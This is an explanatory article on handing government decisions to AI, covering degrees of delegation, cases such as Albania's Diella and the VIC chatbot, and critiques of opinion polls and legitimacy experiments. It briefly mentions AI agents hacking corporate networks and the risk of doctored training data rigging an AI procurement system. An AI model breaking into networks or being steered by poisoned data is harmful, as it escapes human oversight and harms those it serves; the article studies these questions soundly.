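# Handing government decisions to an AI ruler: public willingness, fairness, human judgement and the problem of control

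## What it means to hand government decisions to an AI

Rule by artificial intelligence (AI) is the proposal that a computer system, rather than elected or appointed people, should make decisions that bind the public, such as how fast cars may go on a road or how a district shares out food in a shortage. AI here means software that turns information into predictions, recommendations or choices that used to need a person. An AI ruler is an AI system that makes binding public decisions and has no human authority above it. No country has one. A few candidates have promised to obey a chatbot, Albania has a software "minister", and government offices run many routine programs that calculate benefits or flag files. How close each of these comes to an AI ruler depends on what people have handed over to it.

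The ambition to govern by machine is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described the state as "an artificial man", and the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, treats today's AI politicians as attempts to realise that metaphor. He argues that their promoters share Hobbes's premise that a machine can take in all human activity as information, and that a good enough machine would then act on it more efficiently than people do. Kayser-Bril thinks this premise is false, and adds that Hobbes himself never wholly believed it. To judge whether it is false, one first needs to know how a machine gets from information to a decision.

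### From data to decision

A system that sets the speed limit on a road past a primary school might use traffic counts, crash records and journey times as data. It also needs an objective, which is the quantity it tries to maximise or minimise. The objective usually has several parts, since people want to get to work and also want children to reach school safely, so each part needs a weight that determines how much it counts against the others.

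Some invented numbers make this concrete. At 50 km/h, drivers spend 30,000 hours a year on the road and six people suffer serious injuries. At 30 km/h the figures are 50,000 hours and two injuries. Let the objective be to make the following total as small as possible:

$$C = T + w \cdot S$$

Here $T$ is hours of driving, $S$ is serious injuries, and the weight $w$ is the number of driving hours that count for as much as one injury. With $w$ at 4,000, the total is 54,000 for the higher limit and 58,000 for the lower one, so the output is 50 km/h. With $w$ at 6,000, the totals are 66,000 and 62,000, so the output is 30 km/h. The data are the same in both runs, but the output changes when $w$ passes 5,000. Somebody has to choose $w$, because traffic counts don't supply it.

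Some systems have no formula that anyone could print. Diella, the Albanian "minister", is a face and a voice on top of a large language model, software that learns to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. Nobody tells such a model how much weight to give injuries, but its training still leaves it with trade-offs of some kind, which an outsider has to infer from its answers.

### Four steps from advice to rule

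The same example of a school road can illustrate all the ways a government might involve an AI, from the mildest to the most extreme.

1. The AI advises. The system recommends 30 km/h. The council reads the recommendation, hears the residents and votes, and it is free to vote for 40.
2. The AI applies a rule that people made. The council has voted for 50 km/h in general and 30 when children are arriving or leaving, or when the road is wet. Sensors and software change the sign. Nobody votes on Tuesday morning's limit, but anyone can read the rule and tell whether the sign is right.
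3. The AI makes rules within a mandate, that is, within limits and aims that somebody has authorised. Parliament passes a law under which the system sets the limit on every road in the country, between 20 and 120 km/h, so as to halve serious injuries in ten years without making the average journey more than 5% longer. How to get there is the system's business. If its calculations favour dropping the wet-weather rule and slowing traffic near parked cars, the rule changes without a vote. Parliament can still amend the law or repeal it.
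4. The AI rules. The system sets the limits and also settles how much an injury counts against an hour, or whether injuries count. No council, parliament or court can overrule it or take the power back.

Advice is a form of assistance, because the AI only informs a decision that a human or an elected body makes. Any role beyond advice is delegation, because the AI itself makes the decision that binds people. Delegation is already familiar in government. Many parliaments give their central bank an inflation target and let the bank set the interest rate, an arrangement very close in form to giving an AI a mandate.

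People give up something different at each step. When software applies their rule, they give up an official's discretion to look at the single case and notice, for example, that the school is shut today. When software makes rules within a mandate, they give up writing the rules themselves. They give up revocation, the power to take back what they delegated, only under an AI ruler. These differences depend on who has authority over the software, not on how capable it is, so the same program could advise a council in one country and rule another.

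Real arrangements don't always fit the list neatly. If a council has approved every recommendation for ten years without reading the file, it decides only formally, and its adviser has in practice become its delegate. Mandates also differ in how much discretion they allow. "Keep the limit between 30 and 50" leaves a system very little. A mandate to "promote welfare on the roads" is so broad that it hardly restrains the system, although parliament could still repeal the mandate.

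In *Could AI replace politicians?*, the philosopher Ted Lechterman recommends using AI tools to strengthen human political judgement rather than to replace human decision-makers entirely. His example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that has helped trial groups find agreement on polarising topics while the people in those groups still did the voting.

### Rule by AI, rule through AI, and rule by experts

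Suppose a minister keeps the password to the system that sets speed limits, and lowers the weight it gives to injuries whenever a haulage firm complains. Drivers who object are told that the computer worked out the limit, but the minister is still ruling, using the AI as an instrument. To tell whether the AI or someone else is ruling, it helps to ask who can change the system's objective, weights or mandate, or switch it off. A politician or company that can do any of these things without anyone else's approval is the ruler.

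Two weeks after Diella's launch, Kayser-Bril worried that it could make rigging contracts less risky. The Albanian government had put the system in charge of public procurement (buying goods and works from private firms) without publishing any details of how the software would work. He pointed out that officials who rig a contract for a kickback normally run a risk, because collusion takes organising. A system that nobody can audit removes much of that risk, since someone could alter the code or slip doctored examples into the training data, and the favoured bidder would win without a trace. He accused no one of having done this. But because it is possible, an "AI minister" might concentrate power in human hands and leave very little of it with the machine.

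Technocracy is rule by experts. For example, traffic engineers set the speed limit on a school road because they understand braking distances. Epistocracy is rule by those who know best, and it is broader because it concerns political knowledge in general. One version would give extra votes to citizens who pass a test. The case for an AI ruler relies on the idea behind both, that the better-informed party should decide, though philosophers dispute whether knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. An AI ruler differs from human experts because software has no family affected by its decisions and no job to lose. A traffic engineer drives on the road she regulates, may have a child at the school, and can lose her job or go to prison for taking a bribe.

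Algocracy is a looser idea than any of these. As the sociologist A. Aneesh developed it in 2006, it means rule in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them. A country could drift into algocracy without anyone proposing an AI ruler, by accumulating automatic signs and councils that approve whatever the computer recommends. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested replacing politicians with many AIs rather than a single ruling system. Each citizen would have a personal AI that learns their views and votes accordingly.

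### Candidates who promised to obey a machine

In 2024 Victor Miller stood for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, on a promise to defer to a chatbot called VIC. According to Kayser-Bril, 327 people out of 11,500 voted for him. If Miller had won and kept his promise, VIC would legally have been only an adviser, but it would have made the decisions that Miller signed. Only the promise would have bound him, so he could have ignored VIC the first time it recommended something he strongly objected to. OpenAI, the company whose ChatGPT Miller was using, also had control over VIC, and it cut off his access during the campaign for breaking its rules.

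Miller claimed to be the first to put AI directly on a ballot, a claim Kayser-Bril calls false. A year earlier, the lawyer Andrew Gray had run for the British parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate, guided by an opinion-gathering program called Polis, and won 99 of 36,000 votes. Before that, there was a petition to enter Alisa, a Russian company's voice assistant, in the 2018 presidential election, though there is no sign that its organiser ever submitted the candidacy. Also before Gray's campaign, the makers of SAM, a New Zealand chatbot, presented it as a representative for the future, but its social media accounts stopped posting in 2018, two years before the next general election.

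Romania brought an AI into government without an election. In March 2023, its prime minister unveiled Ion, billed as the world's first AI councillor and meant to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. Ion's role was only to assist, and it is unclear how much it did. Its live dialogue with the prime minister turned out to have been staged, and by early 2025 the official website had stopped responding.

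### Albania's AI "minister"

People cite Diella more often than any other case of an AI in power. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it in September 2025. According to an opinion piece in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025), the public was first told that Diella would oversee and decide on all public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for state contracts, and that Albanian procurement would become "100% corruption-free". That would have delegated decisions to an AI on a national scale. Weighing price against quality across thousands of contracts is closer to making a rule than awarding each contract to the lowest qualified bidder, which applies an existing rule.

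The legal form was more modest, since the two presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September 2025 that appointed Rama and his cabinet made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul those clauses, arguing that they created a new ministerial structure and assigned powers with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

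The lawmakers lost mainly on procedure. The clauses concerned one named office-holder and laid down no general rule, so they fell outside the kind of review the lawmakers had asked for, and a fifth of the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over who holds which powers. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently, and serves to process procurement data faster. The rules on who is eligible for office therefore don't apply to Diella, because it is not a person who could hold one. This is close to a ruling that a machine cannot be a minister. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the clauses down as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve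 për ministren virtuale* (2026), a news report on the full reasoning, which the court released on 9 November.

The judges then went further than the case required. They held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to state bodies and officials. Where the system's results may affect citizens' rights, there must be a clear legal basis, human supervision, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. According to Radio Nacional's summary, responsibility always stays with the official to whom the law gave the power, and the official cannot use the technology as an excuse. On a natural reading, this rules out an AI ruler in Albania, and probably also a system that holds a mandate in its own name. The ruling plainly allows a system to give advice, and it seems to allow software that applies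 a fixed rule, provided that an official answers for its output.

By then, Rama had moved far from describing a minister who decides every tender. At the United Nations on 25 September 2026, he denied that Albania had transferred sovereignty from people to a machine. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes him as saying that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public impact must still be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it.

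Diella appears to have decided very little. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), published for the first anniversary, reported that its role in tenders was still unclear and the project still in development, while the agency that had built it was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. In an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. Day to day, Diella works as a help desk for citizens. The government reported over 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents in a video message released through the avatar in November 2026, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*,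 but these figures have not been independently verified.

That same month Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. He expects the two together to have much greater control over the process. He also said, in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that losing bidders could go through every page by hand. This check restores human authority over the software only if someone can also cancel an award that fails it.

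## What opinion polls say about accepting rule by AI

Hardly anyone has ever had the chance to vote for an AI, so most of the evidence on whether the public would accept one in government comes from opinion polls. Different polls have put the share of people who favour giving AI a large part in government at 4%, 25%, 41% and 51%.

The 4% comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a survey of American adults in June 2025. The 41% comes from a poll of younger American voters less than five months later. Rasmussen Reports published the headline figures in *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), the question wording in *Questions* (2025) and the full results in *Toplines* (2025). Rasmussen, a commercial pollster, partnered with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, on this poll.

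The other two figures come from Spain's IE University, which found 25% support in 2019, according to Bischof's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, and 51% in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021). Both polls predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how people imagined a governing machine then than of what they think of AI now.

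The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, has asked people in dozens of countries about several versions of rule by AI in a series of online surveys called the Global Dialogues. Two American polls from autumn 2026 asked about control over AI instead. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted one, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos conducted the other, which the broadcaster CNA reported.

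In the table, quotation marks show the published wording.

| Poll and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, January 2019 (Bischof) | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | Whether they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions | 25% would |
| IE University, 2021 (The Next Web) | 2,769 Europeans | Support for "reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm" | 51% support |
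| Pew Research Center, 9–15 June 2025 | 2,505 US adults | "How much of a role" AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country" | 4% big, 23% small, 60% none, 13% not sure |
| Rasmussen Reports and Heartland, 31 October–2 November 2025 | 1,496 US likely voters aged 18–39 | Whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions" | 41% support (20% strongly), 49% oppose (34% strongly), 10% not sure |
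| Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9 | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Whether AI "could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives" | 36.6% agree |
| Same round | Same group | How they would most like community decisions to be handled | 49.7% an AI helps them understand and they decide; 8.4% a human decides for them; 3.7% an AI decides for them |
| Same round | Same group | Whether an AI that decides more accurately than humans should decide "the rules everyone lives under" | 65.8% never |
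| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI "stays under human control" | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October 2026 (CNA) | 3,526 US registered voters | Whether AI "could get out of control and risk the future of humankind" | 62% say it could |

None of these questions quite describes an AI ruler. Rasmussen's proposal would leave some human lawmakers in place, without specifying whether they could overrule the AI. In IE's 2021 question, part of the parliament would also remain human. Pew's word "role" covers anything from drafting a briefing to governing alone. The 60% in Pew's poll rejected even a small role, so presumably most of them don't want AI advising the government either.

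Most of Pew's respondents accepted some uses of AI in public life. In the same survey, 70% wanted it to play a big or small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61% in identifying suspects in a crime. Far fewer wanted it to play a role in selecting jurors (33%), governing the country (27%) or judging whether two people could fall in love (19%). People may be willing to let AI look for things on behalf of officials but much less happy for it to make choices about people. This is only a guess, because Pew didn't ask for reasons on these items.

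### Thinking that AI decides better, and wanting it to decide

Round 9 of the Global Dialogues is the most useful of these surveys on AI rule because the same people answered several versions of the question. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. Of the participants, 67% were under 35, and the group was more urban and more often online than most people. The project states that the poll is not nationally representative. The individual percentages are therefore weak evidence about any country's population, but the differences between answers are still informative.

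In this group, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them as their favourite way of handling community decisions. The number of respondents varied a little between questions, but if the same people answered both, at least 32.9% of the group thought AI could decide better and still preferred another arrangement. That is about nine in ten of those who rated AI above elected representatives.

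Only 3.7% of participants wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4% wanted a human to, although elected representatives do this every day. Participants disliked having anyone decide on their behalf. Among the 12% or so who were content to hand the decision over, about three in ten chose the AI, which isn't far from the 36.6% who thought it could do better. These are small numbers, roughly 40 people against 90. The 3.7% figure therefore shows that very few people consider an AI decider ideal, but not how many would choose an AI over a politician if they had to have one or the other.

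Even when participants had to suppose that the AI decides more accurately than humans do, 65.8% said it should never make "the rules everyone lives under", and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Doubts about the AI's competence can't explain these answers unless many participants didn't believe the premise, which does happen with hypothetical questions. At least 45% of every demographic group endorsed another explanation, that humans should decide because the decisions affect humans and not the AI.

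Although 65.8% said "never", the other 34.2% could include nearly all of the 36.6% who rate AI above politicians. The two results therefore conflict less than they first seem to. The main evidence that people rate AI's decisions highly without wanting it to decide is the 3.7% figure.

Support rose when the AI had less to decide. Given a choice between an AI that applies existing rules quickly and a longer in-person meeting, 33.0% of respondents preferred the AI. While 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, only 9.5% were comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place, and only 13.5% would let common ground that an AI had identified become the basis for new policy or rules.

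Nearly half of participants (48.7%) also said that one of the main things stopping them from taking part in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. An AI ruler would not help people who complain that nobody listens to them, since they would still have no vote on the outcome.

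### Is it 37% or 58%?

The Collective Intelligence Project has published two very different figures for what looks like the same question. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of the year, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Its *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises the 2025 rounds, puts agreement at 37% and gives 58% as the figure for trust in chatbots compared with trust in representatives.

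*More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, Tech and Social Cohesion's account of the fourth round, reports that 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. It also reports that 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, gives figures of about 37% for better decisions and 56.6% for trust in chatbots.

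The 58% in the annual review is therefore almost certainly a mislabelled trust figure, and the figure to use is about 37%. The word "local" leaves a slim possibility that the 58% comes from a separate question, but it would then be very different from every other published result on better decisions, including Round 9's 36.6%.

This correction turns an apparent majority into a minority. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the global public consistently reported that AI could make better decisions than government representatives, with slightly more agreement in each round between March and August 2025. The rise may be real, but well under half of participants agreed.

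Trusting a chatbot is also different from wanting it to govern. Someone can trust a chatbot to give honest help with a tenancy dispute without wanting it to write housing law. Since 58% of participants trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials, at least 30% trusted their chatbot but not elected officials. These totals don't show how many people trust chatbots *more* than officials, because some people trust both to different degrees.

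### Anything but politicians

The polls with the highest figures all compared AI with politicians. Rasmussen first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with how effective government officials, agencies and politicians are, then proposed taking power away from lawmakers. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question from "If AI continues to improve" onwards, so its readers saw the 41% figure without the opening statement about unhappiness with government. Pew didn't mention politicians and found 4% in favour of a big role for AI.

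Support for rule by AI may partly reflect distrust of politicians and institutions. Only 27% of Americans said in spring 2026 that they trusted the federal government, down from 33% a year earlier, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. Diego Rubio, who ran the IE University centre behind the 2019 poll, thought its result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute interprets the 2025 result similarly, arguing that young people think their institutions are so broken that an AI could hardly be worse.

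The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about government use of AI, so those who trust government least do not appear to be the keenest on it. The finding comes from a 2025 survey of member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The pattern did not hold between countries, as high-trust countries were not necessarily more optimistic than low-trust ones.

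The OECD finding concerns officials who use AI, so it doesn't refute Rubio and Kendal. Someone who distrusts officials has good reason to expect them to use AI badly, but might welcome an AI that replaced them. The finding does show that losing trust in government doesn't always make people more enthusiastic about AI in government. IE's 2019 question is another reason for caution, because it also asked people to choose between AI and politicians, and three-quarters of respondents did not choose the AI.

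So the comparison with politicians probably raises support, but these polls can't show by how much. Measuring that would take an experiment in which a random half of the sample is asked the same question without the mention of politicians, and one has to turn to academic research for experiments of that kind.

### Questions that invite a yes

Some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it tends to inflate agreement in agree/disagree questions. The "better decisions" item is a question of this kind, and so is one from the 2025 Global Dialogues. According to the project's annual review, 28% agreed that AI should set aside existing rules, or overrule the authorities, when its calculations point to a better result. Agreeing with that statement is close to endorsing an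 AI ruler, yet the 28% is more than seven times the 3.7% who picked an AI decider from a list.

Acquiescence can't explain the whole difference. The two questions came from different rounds and described different situations, and a person may accept an occasional override without wanting AI to decide everything. Still, the form of the question very likely had some effect. A better test would reverse the question for half the participants, asking whether elected representatives could make better decisions than AI, and check whether the two groups' answers mirrored each other.

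The Rasmussen poll let people support or oppose each proposal, which is more balanced, but every question opened with a reason to say yes and none mentioned what might go wrong. The pollsters told respondents that many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court before asking whether an AI should determine individual rights. They mentioned the war in Ukraine before asking whether an AI should control all of the world's largest militaries, and added that the purpose would be to reduce deaths in war.

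Support for AI control was 41% for most policy, 36% for rights and 35% for the militaries. These are very different powers, and one would expect people who had thought about them to worry far more about the last. The small differences in support suggest that many respondents were expressing a general mood, or reacting to the complaint at the start, rather than weighing each proposal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said that the US government should not use AI to determine the target of a military strike. In the Rasmussen poll, almost the same share, 56%, opposed putting an AI in command of the world's largest militaries. The samples differ in age, but a respondent who heard both proposals without an introduction would surely find the second more alarming.

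Heartland also had an interest in a high number, which would strengthen its warning to the public about AI and disillusioned youth. *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025), the Heartland Institute's press release, called the poll "shocking", and Kendal described the results as a dangerous trajectory for a society that values liberty. The question sheet lists StoppingSocialism.com as Rasmussen's partner. Heartland's interest doesn't make the 41% false, and Rasmussen published the wording for anyone to check, but it is a reason to quote the question along with the figure.

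*Artificial Intelligence*, another Rasmussen Reports poll sponsored by Heartland, found that 72% of likely voters of all ages were concerned about AI and 77% supported a law to protect constitutional rights from it. Although the other poll found young voters ready to put AI in charge, both results suit Heartland's message that AI threatens liberty.

IE's 2021 question combined two proposals, reducing the number of members of parliament and giving the vacant seats to an algorithm. Respondents who only wanted fewer politicians had no way to say so. This could explain part of the rise from 25% to 51% in two years, as could changes in the list of countries, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

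### When people can choose advice instead

Rasmussen's question has no suitable answer for someone who would like AI to advise the government, because supporting the proposal goes too far and opposing it sounds like rejecting AI altogether. Pew's respondents could choose "a small role", and 23% did, nearly six times as many as wanted a big one. In Round 9, 49.7% chose the option of an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide.

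That option offered participants both AI assistance and the power to make the decision themselves, so it is unclear how many chose it for the AI and how many for the power. The project also asked separately about help from an AI and help from a human, and AI came out ahead in each area, for example by 46.7% to 35.8% for local services and by 47.8% to 28.0% for spending local taxes. This young, online group does seem to prefer AI help.

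YouGov (2024) asked 4,177 British adults whether it was a good or bad idea for elected leaders to use AI to help with their decisions. The published figures are 2%, 8%, 19%, 54% and 17%, which seem to run from "very good idea" to "very bad idea", followed by "don't know". If so, 73% thought that even using AI for help was a bad idea.

Before asking the question, YouGov told respondents about Victor Miller's campaign in Wyoming, in which the AI would have been an assistant in name only, so their answers may well have been about him.

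A British poll without that introduction found opinion less lopsided. Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, and 41% said that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, while 29% said that it should be widely adopted (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

An assistance option therefore attracts people who would otherwise have to accept or reject delegation outright, but not the 60% of Pew's sample who want no AI in government decisions at all. People also seem to like an AI that informs their own choices much more than one that advises a minister.

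### Who answered

Age alone can't explain the gap between Pew's 4% and Rasmussen's 41%, even though Pew sampled all adults and Rasmussen only likely voters under 40. If a third of American adults are under 40 and 41% of them want an AI to control most public policy, national support would be about 14% even if no older adult agreed. That is more than three times Pew's 4% for a big role. The difference in wording is the most likely other explanation.

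Young people tend to be wary of AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), voters aged 18 to 34 gave AI a net rating of minus 44, meaning that negative views exceeded positive ones by 44 percentage points. Men over 50 were among the most favourable, at plus 2. AP-NORC likewise found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60.

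Age did matter in IE's 2021 poll, where support was over 60% among Europeans aged 25 to 34, against 51% overall. But the gap was only about ten points, and few people had used a chatbot at the time.

Within Rasmussen's young sample, men were more willing than women to let an AI control most policy, by 46% to 37%. Heartland's press release reports 55% support among self-identified conservatives. On the separate question about individual rights, support was 29% among white voters and 50% among Hispanic voters. Each of these figures comes from only part of the 1,496-person sample, so its margin of error is wider than the 3 points Rasmussen gives for the whole sample.

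Support varies much more by country than by age. On IE's 2021 question, 66% of Spaniards were in favour and 69% of Britons were against, so support differed by at least 35 points between the two countries. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it. A worldwide figure such as the 36.6% in Round 9 therefore depends heavily on how many participants come from each country.

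The Collective Intelligence Project tries to match its participants to the world's population. By its own measure of representativeness, the Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 participants, score 40 to 70% higher than the World Values Survey, with some 58,000, on combinations of characteristics such as country, sex and age. The comparison is fair for those characteristics, but Global Dialogues participants take paid surveys online, so they have probably used AI more than other people of the same country, sex and age.

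### What a hypothetical answer is worth

These polls show that not everyone now finds the idea of AI in charge absurd. Leading questions and unusual samples may have inflated the figures of 36.6% and 41%, but a sizeable minority must still be open to the idea. The polls are also good evidence about the objections. The people who said "never" in Round 9 had been told to assume that the AI was more accurate, so better accuracy statistics would probably not change their minds.

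Opinion polls are weak evidence of what people would accept in practice. A respondent who says yes to an AI that controls most public policy doesn't know who would choose its objective, how it would weigh an injury against an hour of driving, or whether parliament could take the power back. Someone might support "an advanced AI system" but be appalled when it raises the speed limit outside a school to 50 km/h. Others might say no to Rasmussen's question but yes to a narrow mandate that parliament can repeal.

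Many people haven't made up their minds. Pew asked respondents whether AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who were not sure rose from 23% to 33%, while the share who said no fell from 63% to 54% and the share who said yes stayed at 13%. In the OECD survey, up to a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or didn't know when asked what to expect from their government's use of AI. Opinion could shift quickly in either direction once there was a real proposal with a price and people arguing for and against it.

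Recent events may already be changing public opinion. Opposition to letting AI pick military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of autumn 2026, a period in which AI agents hacked into corporate networks. Yet the share who feared that AI could get out of control stayed at about 62%. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the most recent poll on 30 October, in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. These polls don't directly measure support for rule by AI, but people who don't want superintelligent AI to exist are unlikely to want it in government.

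Two candidates who said they would consult software in office got few votes. Miller got just under 3% in Cheyenne, and Andrew Gray got about 0.3% in Britain. These results don't cleanly measure the appeal of an AI ruler, because both candidates were human, and unknown candidates without a party usually lose whatever they promise. But the results are still a reason not to take the 41% literally, since a vote for either man had consequences that an answer to a pollster doesn't.

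## Who is willing, and what changes their minds

Most opinion polls ask about either advice from an AI or government by one. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) asked the same people about both, in an online survey of adults in the UK and Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), respondents rated their support for assistance, worded as "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", and for delegation, worded as "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

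The 990 British respondents gave AI assistance an average score of 2.12 and delegation to AI 1.40. The 2,117 Japanese respondents gave them 2.48 and 2.21. All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Nearly four in five British respondents gave delegation the lowest possible score, and almost half gave that score even to an AI that only helps members of parliament.

These averages exclude anyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know", which removed a quarter of the British sample and about a fifth of the Japanese one. The word "robots" may have widened the gap between the countries, since earlier research suggests that Japanese people are more at ease with robots.

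Even in Japan, an AI has not done well in elections. Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, has had an "AI Mayor" candidacy in more than one election. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), its support fell after the first attempt, to only 516 votes in 2022.

The 2024 survey also asked about office work in government. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) reported those answers separately in *Support for AI in Public Administration*. Their paper uses the same fieldwork, so it doesn't count as a replication, and no independent repeat of the survey seems to have appeared yet. The table shows both papers' results.

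| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average | UK: difference for graduates | UK: difference per extra point of trust in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 | +0.45 | +0.13 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Helping members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 | +0.29 | +0.10 |
| Deciding in politicians' place | 1.40 | 2.21 | −0.09 (could be chance) | +0.02 (could be chance) |

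The last two columns come from regressions, which estimate how much scores differ with one trait when the other measured traits are equal. Respondents rated their trust in government from 1 to 7.

Support falls in both countries as the AI gains authority, and only routine tasks in Japan score above the midpoint. In Japan, support drops by about 0.3 points with each step down the table. In the UK, it drops by only 0.11 between complex office work and advising parliament, but by 0.72 between advising and replacing politicians. British respondents seem to regard an AI that decides in politicians' place as different in kind, while Japanese respondents seem to treat it more as a matter of degree.

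### Who says yes

In the UK, graduates are more supportive than non-graduates of every use of AI in the table except delegation. When Pickering and colleagues also controlled for how frightening, beneficial and personally useful people found AI, graduates were less willing than others to let it replace politicians, by 0.16 points in the UK and 0.10 in Japan. Graduates may like AI more in general but be more reluctant to give it political authority.

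Older people in both countries are less willing to delegate, by about 0.01 points for each year of age, so a 65-year-old would score roughly 0.4 points below a 25-year-old. In the UK, age makes no clear difference to whether people want members of parliament to use AI as an aid.

Women scored lower than men on delegation, by 0.17 points in the UK and 0.22 in Japan. Among men and women with the same general attitudes to AI, the British difference shrinks to 0.06, which could be chance, while most of the Japanese difference remains. This suggests that British women are warier of AI in general but have no special objection to AI in parliament.

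The researchers expected people on the political right to be less supportive. In the UK, however, support for delegation rose by 0.04 points with each step to the right on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.4 points from one end to the other. The researchers suggest that British conservatives may associate AI with economic growth, but call this speculative. In the paper's discussion, they describe support in Japan as higher on the left, but their regressions show no significant link with ideology there.

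Attitudes to AI itself matter more than most of these traits. In both countries, people who agreed completely that AI scares them scored about half a point lower on delegation than people who disagreed completely. In Japan the best predictor was agreement with the statement "I know how AI technology can help me". People who agreed completely with it scored almost a full point higher than people who disagreed completely. A pleasant experience with a chatbot might therefore make people more open to AI in government, although these surveys can't show whether the attitude to AI or the willingness to delegate came first.

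People's age, sex, education, politics and even feelings about AI are poor predictors of whether they would accept an AI ruler. All the measured traits together account for only 13% of the variation in British answers on delegation and 12% in Japanese answers.

### Having a say, a fair process and a good result

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy depends on whether people can take part and whether those in charge respond to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process is, for example, open, fair and accountable. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decision works for the people it affects. When a council sets the speed limit outside a school, parents supply the input by voting and by speaking at the meeting. Publishing the crash records and the reasons for the decision is part of the throughput, and fewer injured children would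 be the output.

People can judge these separately, and Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured how an AI affects each. In April 2019 they gave 572 people in a German online panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with the same pie chart of how the money was divided. About a third read that EU politicians had decided the budget. The others read either that an AI had decided it alone or that an AI had proposed it and politicians had passed it.

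The AI acting alone scored lowest on all three kinds of legitimacy. On scales built from five-point answers, it scored 0.49 below the politicians for input legitimacy and 0.35 below them for throughput legitimacy. On the two measures of output legitimacy, people rated their acceptance of the budget 0.35 lower when an AI had decided it, and thought the budget less likely to achieve goals such as protecting the environment (3.15 against 3.37).

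Starke and Lünich had predicted that people would rate the AI's output above the politicians', because people often think of computers as accurate and objective. But people liked an identical budget less after reading that a machine had drawn it up. An AI that governed well might therefore get little credit for it, at least at first.

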